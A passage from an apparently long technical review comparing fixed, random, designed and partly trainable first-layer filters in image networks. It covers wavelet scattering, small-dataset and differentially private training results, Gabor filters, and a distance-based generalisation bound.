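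With just one random filter per output map, the frozen network also matched its trained counterpart once the first group of layers had about 128 maps instead of 16. Deepening the network to about 260 layers had the same effect. The random filters in these networks span only about a ninth of the possible filters in a typical layer, so freezing restricts individual layers, but a wide or deep network has enough other ways to combine features.

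The small advantage of frozen filters also depended on passing their responses directly to the mixing step. Most networks first normalise the responses and replace negative values with zero. When Gavrikov and Keuper restored both operations, with 64 filters per output map, frozen filters reached 93.3% and trained ones 94.7%.

Frozen random filters fell further behind trained ones as filter size grew from 3×3 to 9×9, though adding more random filters narrowed the difference. The weights in large trained filters vary most near the centre, while random weights vary equally everywhere, and mixtures of random filters did not reproduce the sharp patterns of trained 9×9 filters. First layers often have the largest filters in a network. A common design uses 64 filters of 7×7 pixels over three colours. Each filter has 147 weights, so combinations of 64 random filters cannot produce every possible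 filter. The choice of fixed values should therefore matter more in such a layer than in a 3×3 layer with plenty of mixing.

### Filters computed from infrared images

Filters are easiest to design for everyday photographs, because what trained networks detect in them is well known. Infrared images show heat instead of reflected light, and collecting and labelling them is expensive. In *Few Shot Learning For Infra-Red Object Recognition*, Arif and Mahalanobis (2021) used a public set of infrared images of military-style ground targets, all vehicles. They computed the filters for a simple network's lowest layer from the statistics of the training images, using methods such as clustering, instead of learning them through the classification task or drawing them by hand.

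With a relatively small training set, this network did better than one that learned everything from scratch and better than a reused VGG-16, a much larger standard network. It also did better than a standard network when only its last few layers were retrained, on a handful of images, to add a new type of vehicle.

This supports supplying the first layer's filters in advance in a field where filters from ordinary photographs may not fit. But neither comparison shows that the specific filter values were responsible. VGG-16 differs from the simple network in its whole architecture, and learning from scratch differs in how the first layer gets its weights. A comparison with random filters of the same size and number, in the same network, would test whether the statistics of infrared images helped.

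### What a random-filter control has to show

Linse and colleagues tested random filters in their network, which uses 16 hand-picked kernels at every depth. With 2,040 training photographs of flowers, the network scored 80.7% with frozen edge filters and 74.0% with frozen random ones. An ordinary network of similar layout scored 73.4%. Almost all of the 7.3-point gain over the ordinary network disappeared when the filters were random, which is good evidence that the edge filters were responsible for it. Training the 16 kernels from a random start raised the score only to 74.5%, so training did not produce equally good filters.

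Mixing did not make up for the random filters' lower accuracy here because the network applies only one kernel to each feature map after the first layer and replaces negative responses with zero before combining them. In a network that mixes many filters directly, random and designed filters can produce the same set of combined filters. A difference in accuracy would then reflect how easily training finds a good combination, rather than a difference in what the network can detect.

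A fair control also has to match the designed filters in scale and in simple properties such as whether their weights sum to zero. The weights of Linse and colleagues' edge filters do, so these filters do not respond to uniform brightness, unlike most random filters. Subtracting the average weight from each random filter would separate the benefit of detecting edges from the benefit of excluding uniform brightness. Researchers can also test whether the designer's choice of settings matters by keeping a filter's general shape and randomising only its settings, as with wavelets that start with random widths and angles.

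A fair comparison needs several draws of random filters, since Saxe and colleagues found that results could differ a lot from draw to draw. The pooling, learning rate and other settings also need to be chosen separately for the random filters. If researchers tune the network around the designed filters and then swap in random ones, part of the difference in results will come from the tuning.

Dataset size also affects the comparison, as the NORB results show. A designed filter that outperforms a random one on 2,000 images may still do worse than a trained one on 50,000, so testing a claim about small datasets requires comparing all three kinds of filter at several training sizes.

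## Wavelet scattering in place of the first layers

Jarrett and colleagues found that the steps after a filter could matter more than the filter's values. The scattering transform specifies both the filters and the steps after them, as a fixed cascade of wavelet filters, absolute values and averaging. It can replace several early layers. Mallat (2011) proved its main mathematical properties in *Group Invariant Scattering*. Adding trained layers on top of it makes a hybrid network.

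### How the transform works

A wavelet here is much like a Gabor filter, but its weights sum to exactly zero. Rotating one wavelet to L angles and stretching it to J widths, each twice the one before, gives L × J wavelets. With L = 8 and J = 2, there are 16.

The transform starts by convolving the image with every wavelet. Each wavelet is really a pair of striped patterns, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from the other. The next step squares the pair's two responses at each position, adds them and takes the square root. (Mathematicians treat the pair as one complex number, and this is its absolute value.) The result measures how strongly that part of the image contains stripes of that width and angle, regardless of exactly where the bright and dark bands fall. Finally, the transform averages these values over a window about 2^J pixels wide and keeps one average for every 2^J pixels in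 each direction. If x is the image, ψ₁ a wavelet, φ the averaging window and ∗ convolution, then:

First-order coefficient = |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ

The absolute value has to come before the averaging, or positive and negative responses would cancel out, as they did in Jarrett and colleagues' networks without rectification. Bruna and Mallat (2012) note in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that no linear step could prevent this cancellation.

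Averaging blurs the pattern of strong and weak responses inside the window. To recover some of that pattern, the transform applies the wavelets again, this time to the absolute values from the first round:

Second-order coefficient = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ

The second wavelet, ψ₂, is always wider than the first. The absolute values of the first wavelet's output vary more slowly than the stripes that produced them, so a narrower second wavelet would produce almost no output.

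A simplified example with two strips of nine pixels shows what each step contributes. The first filter subtracts each pixel from the next. The second filter is applied to the absolute values of these differences, four neighbours at a time, and subtracts the sum of the left two from the sum of the right two.

| | One edge | Fine stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
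| First filter's responses | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Average response | 1 | 0 |
| Average absolute response (first order) | 1 | 1 |
| Average absolute response of the second filter (second order) | 6.4 | 0 |

Without absolute values, the stripes average to zero, just as a blank strip does. Taking absolute values makes their average nonzero, but gives them the same first-order value as the edge. The second filter distinguishes the stripes from the edge because the stripes' response is even, while the edge's is concentrated in one place. Bruna and Mallat show the same effect in two full images, one with smooth regions and sharp boundaries and the other a uniform texture. The images have equal first-order coefficients and differ only in their second-order ones.

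The transform also keeps a plain local average of the image, x ∗ φ. The number of channels (feature maps) for each colour is therefore:

1 + J·L + ½·J·(J − 1)·L² = 1 + 16 + 64 = 81

The 64 second-round channels come from combining eight angles for the narrow wavelet with eight for the wide one. Each colour has 81 channels in total, so three colours have 243. For a 32×32 image, each channel is an 8×8 grid, so the transform turns 3,072 numbers into 15,552. A third round is possible, but researchers usually stop at two because little of the signal is left.

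### What it guarantees and what it discards

Mallat proved that the coefficients change only slightly when an image shifts or deforms slightly. Leaving out a small term for uneven stretching, the bound is:

Change in coefficients ≤ C · (size of the signal) · (largest shift / 2^J + largest stretch)

The constant C depends on the wavelets and the number of rounds. A one-pixel shift adds 1/4 to the bracket with a 4-pixel window and 1/16 with a 16-pixel window. A 5% stretch adds 0.05 at any window width.

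Tolerating shifts alone is easy. The Fourier transform measures how strong each stripe frequency is across the whole image, and those strengths don't change when the image moves. But a 1% stretch turns 100 stripes across the image into 99, which is a different frequency, so the Fourier description can change completely. A wavelet responds to a band of frequencies, and the band is wider for finer stripes, so 99 and 100 stripes produce nearly the same response.

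The transform is meant to stay somewhat sensitive to deformation because, as Bruna and Mallat point out, enough deformation turns a handwritten one into a seven. The guarantee also covers only the fixed stage. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, trained a linear classifier on scattering coefficients and could still fool it with pixel changes that were hard to see.

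Averaging discards information about exact position, and a larger window discards more of it. Oyallon and colleagues tested this by starting from random noise and adjusting it until its scattering coefficients matched those of a 256×256 photograph. With J of 2, 3 or 4, the result closely resembled the photograph. From J = 5, some corners and borders were wrong, and by J = 7 little except texture remained. They therefore kept J below 5 in their networks.

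The local average preserves coarse brightness and colour, which the edge filters of Linse and colleagues discard. When the window is small, it also holds most of the signal's energy, meaning its sum of squares. Bruna and Mallat measured this on Caltech-101 photographs using similar wavelets. At J = 2, the local average held 88% of the energy, the first-order coefficients 12% and the second-order coefficients 0.35%, despite taking up 64 of the 81 channels. The second-order share rose to 22% at J = 7. Low-energy coefficients can still help tell classes apart, but a hybrid with J = 2 may depend mostly on its local averages and first-order coefficients.

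### Results with few training images

Oyallon and colleagues put a trained 12-layer network on top of a scattering transform with J = 2 and compared it with WRN-16-8, which learns all 16 of its layers. They trained both on subsets of CIFAR-10, using five different subsets of each size. The table gives accuracy on new images:

| Training images | Hybrid | WRN-16-8 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
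| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% | +4.2 |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% | +8.2 |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% | +2.0 |
| 50,000 (all) | 93.1% | 95.7% | −2.6 |

The advantages at 100 and 500 images are much larger than the variation between subsets, but the advantage at 1,000 images is not, since the standard errors were 1.1 and 1.8 points. The crossover size for this pair of networks is therefore somewhere between about 1,000 and 50,000 images.

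It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the wavelets. The hybrid has fewer trained layers and works on an 8×8 grid from the start, and either could help on a small dataset. Replacing the wavelets with random filters in the same cascade would have tested this, but Oyallon and colleagues compared the hybrid only with networks that learn every layer. They also kept most of the training settings meant for the full dataset, though they trained for many more passes. These settings came from work on ordinary networks, so they may have hurt the hybrid's performance on the full dataset. They may also have been poor for WRN-16-8 on 100 images. In 2022, other researchers reran the comparison with stronger baselines.

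The second small-data test used STL-10, a set of 96×96 photographs in ten classes. Oyallon and colleagues trained a hybrid on ten predefined sets of 1,000 images and got an average accuracy of 76.0%. The best earlier network trained only on the labelled images scored 70.1%, and its designers used another 4,000 labelled images to choose its settings. The best method that also learned from STL-10's 100,000 unlabelled images scored 75.4%, about the same as the hybrid. But the 70.1% comes from another group's older network, while the hybrid's trained part was a modern wide residual network, so the 5.9-point difference reflects several years of progress in network design as well as the effect of scattering.

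Another of their experiments does compare wavelets with random filters. On ImageNet, a linear classifier reached 17.4% accuracy on scattering coefficients and 12.9% on the outputs of a random convolutional network of similar design. Features that other groups had learned from unlabelled images reached up to 34.7%.

On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, a linear classifier on scattering coefficients scored 62.8%. Jarrett and colleagues got almost exactly the same score with two stages of fixed random filters, although the classifiers and procedures differed. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) then inserted three layers between the coefficients and the classifier. They had trained these layers on a million ImageNet photographs, and adding them raised the score by 20 points, to 82.9%.

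### Did scattering free capacity?

On ImageNet, Oyallon and colleagues compared a hybrid with ten learned layers with ResNet-18, a standard network that learns 18. They used the same training procedure for both:

| | Hybrid | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned layers | 10 | 18 |
| Parameters | 12.8 million | 11.7 million |
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 68.9% |

The hybrid matched ResNet-18 with fewer learned layers but 9% more parameters, so scattering freed capacity only if capacity is measured in layers. The hybrid's ten layers are wide, starting with 256 feature maps compared with 64 in ResNet-18, so it partly trades depth for width. Testing a ten-layer network of the same width on top of a different fixed stage would show how much the wavelets contributed.

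Their simpler ImageNet network has the same ambiguity. It applies three learned 1×1 convolutions to scattering coefficients with J = 4, so until its last few layers it handles each 16×16 patch of the image separately. With six learned layers, it scored 57.0%, compared with 56.9% for AlexNet, which has eight. But the later ResNet-18 beats AlexNet by 12 points with a fifth of the parameters, so matching AlexNet doesn't take much capacity.

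Oyallon and colleagues found better evidence by replacing the scattering transform with learned layers. They trained a hybrid to 91.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, froze its later layers, and trained a five-layer network in place of the transform. The resulting network came within one percentage point of the original. Fewer than five layers seemed to do worse, though they didn't study this closely. So the transform does what an ordinary network needs several layers to do. A network can learn those layers from 50,000 images, but the hybrid's advantage on 500 images suggests that learning them from so few is much harder.

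Oyallon and colleagues also examined what the first trained layer does with the wavelets' responses. In the six-layer ImageNet network, it mostly combined responses from neighbouring angles, which makes its output less sensitive to small rotations. They re-expressed the layer's weights by how quickly they vary with angle and set 80% of the resulting numbers to zero. Without retraining, the network lost only about two points of accuracy. The layer was therefore learning another simple geometric regularity that a designer could have built in, rather than the shapes of object parts such as petals or wings.

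### Training with privacy noise

Some of the most striking results for scattering come from private training, where the dataset may be large but the network can learn only a little from each image. Hospitals might need this for medical scans, because an attacker can sometimes recover training images from an ordinary trained network. Differential privacy limits how much any one image can affect the result, and a smaller value of the parameter ε makes the limit stricter. Apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions, adding or removing one image can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 20 for ε = 3.

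During training, each image produces a gradient, a list of proposed corrections with one entry for every trained weight. The usual private method shrinks any gradient whose overall length exceeds a fixed limit, so that no image has too much influence. It then averages the gradients over a batch and adds random noise to every entry. Each step uses up some of the privacy allowance, which limits the number of steps.

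Training more weights makes the noise more harmful, because noise is added to each trained weight separately while the limit on length applies to the whole gradient. With four times as many trained weights, the total noise is twice as long, but the length of the useful signal doesn't increase. Fixed weights aren't updated, so they receive no noise. Computing an image's scattering coefficients uses only that image, so it causes no loss of privacy.

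In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) tested scattering under these conditions. Using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ε = 3, they got these accuracies:

| Network | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on scattering coefficients | 67.0% |
| Small convolutional network on scattering coefficients | 69.3% |
| Convolutional network trained end to end | 59.2% |

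Even with the worst settings tested, the linear classifier scored 59.5%, slightly more than the end-to-end network scored with its best settings. The advantage was smaller on easier datasets. With the best settings, the linear classifier scored 98.8% against the network's 98.2% on handwritten digits, and 89.8% against 86.2% on pictures of clothing.

The number of trained weights did not explain this. For the digits and clothing, the linear classifier had about 40,000 weights to train and the end-to-end network had 26,000. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh shrank the end-to-end network from 551,000 weights to 168,000, close to the linear classifier's 155,000, and its accuracy barely changed.

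They found that training speed was a better explanation. With noisy gradients, the best step size was about a tenth of the usual one, because small steps let the noise average out. At that step size, each network learned about as fast with noise as without it. But the networks trained on scattering coefficients had less to learn, so in both cases they learned much faster than the end-to-end network and got further before the privacy allowance ran out.

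This also means that the private results are not evidence about overfitting. Private training leaves little room for it, since no single image can have much influence. In a later study, *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022), a network trained at ε = 8 scored 81.5% on its training images and 79.7% on held-out images. Scattering helps in private training because the network can extract little from the data. A small dataset also limits what a network can extract, but training can run for any number of steps, and the network can memorise the examples.

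Tramèr and Boneh tested how much more data end-to-end training would need by adding to CIFAR-10 up to 500,000 similar images that another network had labelled automatically. At ε = 3, the end-to-end network needed roughly half a million images, about ten times as many, to overtake the scattering features. They warned that needing this much data would rule out end-to-end training for many medical uses.

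They also found an easier way to beat scattering, using features learned from public images. A linear classifier on features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs reached 92.7% accuracy at ε = 2, more than 20 points above their best scattering result, which had a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 3).

### How later methods changed the result

The tenfold figure did not last, because it depended on how well the end-to-end network was trained. De and colleagues improved the training method and used much larger networks. They normalised the responses within each image, used batches of up to 16,384 images, averaged the gradients from several altered copies of each image before adding noise, and averaged the weights over time. On the same 50,000 images at ε = 3, their end-to-end network scored 70.7%, 11.5 points more than Tramèr and Boneh's and slightly more than scattering. The better training method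 improved accuracy about as much as adding several hundred thousand images.

Scattering was still more accurate under stronger privacy, with 60.3% against 56.8% at ε = 1 and 67.2% against 65.9% at ε = 2. It had little room to improve under weaker privacy, since Tramèr and Boneh's linear classifier reached only 71.1% without noise. De and colleagues' network reached 81.4% at ε = 8. The crossover has the same form as in the least-squares calculation, but it depends on the amount of noise rather than the number of images.

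Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, beat scattering at ε = 1 without using any real public images. They generated abstract pictures with an untrained image generator and trained a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. They froze this network and used a small part of the privacy allowance to train a linear classifier on its features. They then used the rest to train all the layers. The resulting model reached 72.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 12 points more than scattering.

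Most of that improvement came from the last stage. By their estimate, replacing scattering with their frozen features gained about two points at ε = 3, while the full method gained more than ten. Without noise, the frozen features reached a ceiling of 74.05%, similar to that of scattering, while training all layers from the same starting point reached 91.7%. Features obtained without real photographs were thus about as good as wavelets when frozen, and far better as a starting point for further training.

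In an earlier comparison, they found that this starting point added 2.7 points over random weights in training without noise, and 12.5 points with the noise needed for ε = 1. Prior knowledge helped several times more when the network could learn less from the data.

Features learned from real photographs remain well ahead on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet network in the last row comes from De and colleagues, who trained all its layers further on CIFAR-10:

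| Starting point | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, then a small trained network (Tramèr and Boneh) | 60.3% | 67.2% | not tested |
| Random weights (De and colleagues) | 56.8% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Features from synthetic pictures (Tang and colleagues) | 72.3% | 77.3% | 85.3% |
| Features from ImageNet (De and colleagues) | 94.8% | 95.4% | 96.6% |

The benefit of freezing the ImageNet features also depended on the noise. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training images each, De and colleagues got 70.3% accuracy at ε = 1 by training only the last layer and 67.4% by training every layer. Training every layer was slightly better at ε = 2, and at ε = 8 it reached 81.8%, compared with 77.6% for training only the last layer.

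CIFAR-10 flatters pretrained features, because its cats, ships and lorries resemble what ImageNet contains. Medical images are a harder test and a more realistic use of private training. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, used about 224,000 chest X-rays and 35,000 photographs of the retina. They scored each network by how reliably it ranks images that show a condition above those that don't, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect:

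| Images and network | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: scattering, then a small trained network | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| X-rays: wide network from random weights | 76.9% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| X-rays: wide network pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Retinas: scattering, then a small trained network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Retinas: wide network from random weights | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
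| Retinas: wide network pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

On the X-rays, pretraining on photographs gave almost no advantage over scattering at ε = 1. With further tuning at ε = 3, a scattering network reached 82.2%, matching the best result from a very large network pretrained on two billion captioned images from the internet. Wavelets can therefore compete with pretraining when privacy is strict and the images look unlike everyday photographs. On the retinal images, however, the ImageNet network was clearly better at every level of privacy, so an unfamiliar kind of image doesn't by itself make pretrained features useless.

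The results without privacy come closest to an ordinary comparison of fixed and learned early layers. The network that started from random weights beat scattering by almost seven points on 224,000 X-rays but lost to it by seven on 35,000 retinal images. This is consistent with learned layers overtaking scattering somewhere between the two dataset sizes, but the tasks differ in much more than size. Mokhtari and colleagues stopped the training without privacy early because of overfitting, so a shortage of retinal images may well have contributed to the loss. But a better training method might change the ranking, since all these networks scored far below the best published result on the retinal images, which was 95.1% from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

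## Built-in filters that training may adjust

Engineers can start with a designed filter and let training change it. They can limit the change by restricting the filter to a particular form, such as a wavelet, or by adding a penalty that grows as the weights move away from their designed values. Tang and colleagues' features worked far better as a starting point than when frozen, so designed filters might also do better if training can adjust them.

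### Why a partial adjustment can beat both extremes

A single weight shows the effect. Suppose the designer's value is wrong by b. The value learned from the data alone is right on average, but has an average squared error of v, which falls as the number of examples grows. If training moves the weight a fraction t of the way from the designed value to the learned one, then:

Average squared error = (1 − t)²·b² + t²·v

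Fixing the weight (t = 0) gives an error of b², and learning it freely (t = 1) gives an error of v. The best choice, t = b²/(b² + v), gives an error of b²·v/(b² + v), which is lower than both. If b² and v are both 1, fixing and free learning do equally well, and t = 0.5 cuts the error to 0.5. If v falls to 0.1, the best mixture gives an error of 0.09, hardly better than free learning. Partial adjustment should therefore help most near the crossover size. However, t is hard to choose because b isn't known in advance.

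### Four numbers per wavelet

In *Parametric Scattering Networks*, Gauthier, Thérien and colleagues (2022) let training adjust the wavelets in a scattering transform but required them to remain wavelets. Four numbers describe each wavelet: the angle of its stripes, their width, the size of the bell-shaped window over them, and how elongated that window is. The transform for CIFAR-10 has 16 wavelets, so training adjusts 64 numbers in its first stage. The transform's output goes to a wide residual network, which is also trained.

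They compared this hybrid with several others and with WRN-16-8, the ordinary network that Oyallon and colleagues had used. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs:

| First stage | 100 images | 500 | 1,000 | All 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 38.8% | 63.0% | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| Designed wavelets, fixed | 43.2% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 92.3% |
| Designed wavelets, four numbers each adjustable | 43.6% | 63.1% | 70.1% | 93.6% |
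| Designed wavelets, every pixel adjustable | 39.2% | 54.1% | 57.6% | 93.0% |
| Random wavelets, fixed | 32.1% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 85.4% |
| Random wavelets, four numbers each adjustable | 41.4% | 59.8% | 67.4% | 93.4% |

Fixed wavelets beat the ordinary network by 4.4 points with 100 images and lost by 1.3 points with 500, so the crossover is somewhere between those sizes. In Oyallon and colleagues' 2018 comparison, the fixed hybrid was still well ahead at 500 images. Both networks have since improved at that size, the ordinary one by 16.5 points and the hybrid by only 7. Gauthier and colleagues trained on images altered by AutoAugment, a preset collection of distortions and colour changes. Without it, their fixed hybrid scored 52.8% with 500 images, slightly below the 2018 result. The crossover size therefore depends heavily on how well people train the networks.

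Adjusting the wavelets added 1.5 points at 500 images and 2.0 at 1,000, a large gain for 64 adjustable numbers. It raised the crossover, where the adjustable hybrid and the ordinary network tied, to about 500 images. With 100 images, the gain over fixed wavelets was only 0.4 points, less than the variation between runs.

The paper gives two parameter counts for the ordinary network. One is 22.3 million, close to the hybrids' 22.6 million, in which case size should not explain the differences. The other, in its table of computing requirements, is 11 million, the usual figure for WRN-16-8. If 11 million is correct, the hybrids were about twice as large.

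When training could change every pixel of the same designed wavelets, accuracy on 1,000 images fell to 57.6%, more than ten points lower than when they were left fixed. This supports the idea that errors in early weights do disproportionate harm, but overfitting may not be the only cause. Gauthier and colleagues also tested a linear classifier directly on the wavelet features, using all 50,000 images. Letting training adjust four numbers per wavelet raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 69.6%, while letting it adjust every pixel lowered accuracy to 64.5%, so training may have had trouble improving individual pixels. Learning early filters freely is not always harmful, since the ordinary network learned all its filters from random weights and still reached 71.4% on 1,000 images.

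The random wavelets keep the general shape but have random angles, widths and windows. When fixed, they did 11 to 15 points worse than the designed ones on the small training sets. This suggests that the designer's settings matter, but the random and designed wavelets also differ in scale. By the paper's formulas, about 85% of the random windows were larger than the largest designed window, and none of the random wavelets had stripes as fine as those of the narrower designed wavelets. Some of the performance gap may therefore come from missing fine detail rather than from a poor spread of angles.

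With 1,000 images, training the random wavelets' 64 numbers raised accuracy from 52.8% to 67.4%, almost as high as with the fixed designed wavelets. Even with only 100 images, accuracy rose by nine points. The random wavelets also moved closer to the designed arrangement as they trained, which suggests that the standard design is sensible.

The adjustment may not need labels. Gauthier and colleagues trained the wavelets on unlabelled CIFAR-10 images so that altered copies of the same image gave similar outputs. A linear classifier trained on 500 labelled images then scored 52.9%, compared with 52.7% when the wavelets were trained with labels and 48.1% when they were fixed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from matching the wavelets to the images rather than to the classes.

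### Textures, X-rays and simulated universes

Gauthier and colleagues also ran the same comparison on photographs of materials and on chest X-rays. The photographs, from the KTH-TIPS2 dataset, show four samples of each of 11 materials. The networks trained on 1,188 images, covering one sample of each material, and then had to recognise the materials in images of the other three samples. The X-rays are of people with and without COVID-19.

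| First stage | Textures, 1,188 images | X-rays, 100 images | X-rays, 500 | X-rays, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 51.2% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Designed wavelets, fixed | 68.8% | 80.9% | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| Designed wavelets, adjustable | 69.2% | 81.2% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| Random wavelets, fixed | 66.3% | 80.6% | 86.7% | 90.6% |

On textures, fixed wavelets beat the ordinary network by almost 18 points, at a training size where they lost on CIFAR-10. Random wavelets did nearly as well, so most of the advantage comes from what the two sets share, including the wavelet shape, the absolute values and the averaging, rather than from the designer's choice of angles and widths. These shared features suit textures because the average strength of stripes at each scale is much more informative about a material than the position of any particular stripe. The training images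 also vary less than their number suggests, since they show only 11 samples.

The wavelets trained on textures moved further from their starting values than those trained on the other datasets, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, less than the standard error. The texture wavelets became less selective about angle, while those trained on CIFAR-10 and X-rays became more selective. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that recognising objects relies more on edges than recognising textures does.

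On the X-rays, the lead of the adjustable wavelets grew from less than one percentage point at 100 images to almost five at 1,000. Any crossover must come at a larger training size. Nearly 16,000 training images were available, but the study reports no results for subsets of more than 1,000. The test set has only 400 images, so one percentage point is four X-rays. The study also left out pretrained networks.

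Cosmologists have a similar shortage of data because detailed simulations of the universe are expensive. Pedersen, Eickenberg and Ho (2023), in *Learnable wavelet neural networks for cosmological inference*, trained networks to estimate properties of simulated universes from maps of quantities such as gas temperature. Their hybrid had 16 adjustable wavelets that began with random settings, followed by three learned convolutional layers. They compared it with an ordinary 12-layer network:

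| Maps in the dataset | Error in matter density: ordinary | Hybrid | Error in clumpiness: ordinary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.1% | 6.3% | 9.0% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.6% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

The hybrid still outperformed the ordinary network with 10,000 maps. It had about 2 million parameters and the ordinary network about 20 million, so some of its advantage may have come from its smaller size rather than the wavelets. Pedersen and colleagues did not report a version with fixed wavelets, which would have shown how much adjusting them contributed.

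They also built a much smaller network that averages each wavelet response over the whole map and feeds the averages to a linear layer. With 654 parameters, it estimated clumpiness to within 2.8% from 1,000 maps of dark matter. Training changed the widths and shapes of its most important wavelets considerably but their angles very little, presumably because the simulated universes have no preferred direction.

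### Gabor filters as a form and as a starting point

Restricting a filter's form can also help for reasons unrelated to overfitting. In *GaborNet*, Alekseev and Bobe (2019) restricted the first-layer filters of ordinary convolutional networks to the Gabor form, so training could change only those filters' settings, such as angle and stripe width. On a set of 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, after 90 passes through the training data, the Gabor network scored 79.2% on held-out images and the ordinary network scored 72.6%. Their scores on the training images were 79.6% and 73.2%. Both networks had a generalisation gap of less than one point, so the ordinary network was underfitting, and the Gabor filters helped by making the training data easier to fit.

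The advantage was smaller on larger datasets. On 250,000 photographs of facial expressions, it was 1.1 points, and the Gabor network had the wider generalisation gap (7.9 points compared with 5.6). On ImageNet, the Gabor version of AlexNet scored 0.7 points lower than the original. Gabor filters may help on small datasets and hurt on large ones, but the tasks and networks also differed between these comparisons.

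In *GaborNet*, the filters remain Gabor filters throughout training. *Enhancing CNNs Performance on Object Recognition Tasks with Gabor Initialization* (2023) describes a looser approach, in which the first layer starts with 15×15-pixel Gabor filters and training can change any of their weights. The experiments compared two versions of this approach with two kinds of random start on six object datasets. The four methods were ranked by accuracy on each dataset, with 1 the best. The Gabor versions had average ranks of about 1.2 and 1.8, and the random starts about 3.3 and 3.7. The Gabor networks also tended to need fewer passes through the data. This is fair evidence that the starting point alone can help, but the experiments used whole datasets, so they don't show whether it helps more when images are scarce. The result also may not apply to small filters, since a 3×3 grid is too coarse to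 represent a recognisable Gabor pattern.

Starting weights can also give a network the structure of convolution. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and learn how to combine them, without sliding filters over the image, and they do poorly on small datasets. Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024), in *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, chose the starting weights so that the transformer initially combines patches much as a convolutional network would. Training can then replace this arrangement if another fits the data better. They reported the best results to date for transformers trained on limited data, on benchmarks including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

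### Penalising distance from the designed weights

The most flexible approach lets training change every weight but penalises the total distance moved. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) built a convolutional network whose initial weights compute an exact scattering transform. They first trained only a linear classifier on its outputs, then the whole network, including connections between channels that had started at zero. In the second stage, they penalised the filters for moving away from their original values. Their main aim was to keep the trained network understandable, but they also proved a bound on its error.

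Let R be the largest distance the weights may move, measured as the square root of the sum of their squared changes, and M the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within distance R of the start satisfies:

Error rate on new data ≤ margin error on training data + 4·√[(R²·h·ln(4dh)/τ² + ln(6M/δ)) / (M − 1)]

The margin error is the share of training images on which the correct class's score does not exceed every other class's score by more than a chosen margin, γ. The network has d weight matrices, none with more than h rows or columns. The quantity τ measures stability. For any network within distance R, changing each weight matrix by up to τ must change every class score by less than γ/4.

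Before looking at the data, the proof places a bell-shaped cloud of possible weights around the starting point. After training, it places a cloud of the same width around the trained weights. Because the network tolerates small changes, at least half of the networks in the second cloud have scores close to those of the trained one. The data therefore only had to determine the weights approximately. The information this requires is the squared distance between the clouds' centres divided by twice their squared width. A general theorem divides this information by the number of examples and takes the square root. For a fixed τ, and ignoring the smaller logarithmic term, doubling the distance doubles the allowed gap, and quadrupling the number of examples halves it.

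The bound gives little information about the actual size of the gap. With ten weight matrices of at most 100 rows or columns, R equal to τ, δ equal to 0.05, and 10,000 examples, the added term is 1.16, so the bound allows an error rate above 100%. Zhang and colleagues offer it as a reason to limit movement, not as a numerical guarantee. They also proved that scattering networks are stable in the required sense, but the τ they obtained shrinks as R increases. As a result, the bound grows faster than in proportion to distance for networks that apply wavelets more than once.

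The bound holds for any starting point chosen without the training data, including random numbers, so it does not prove that wavelets are a good place to start. Wavelets have an advantage only if an accurate network lies closer to them than to a random start, which has to be tested by experiment. The theory also does not fully cover the tested networks, which included batch normalisation, a rescaling step absent from the stability proof. The distance in the theorem includes the classifier's weights as well as the filters, but the penalty applied only to the filters.

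The experiments used four datasets: DTD, with photographs of 47 kinds of texture; EuroSAT, with satellite images sorted by land use; MINC-2500, with photographs of materials; and SuroTex, a large texture collection. The smallest training subsets had between one and nine images per class. The table compares accuracy on these subsets with accuracy on the full training sets:

| Dataset and share of training images | Random start | Fixed wavelets | Wavelet start, no penalty | Wavelet start, strong penalty | Fixed wavelets, learned mixing |
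|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 11.1% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 19.1% | 6.9% |
| DTD, all | 34.1% | 35.4% | 43.3% | 40.8% | 21.9% |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 45.4% | 27.8% | 64.8% | 62.8% | 43.9% |
| EuroSAT, all | 92.0% | 87.1% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
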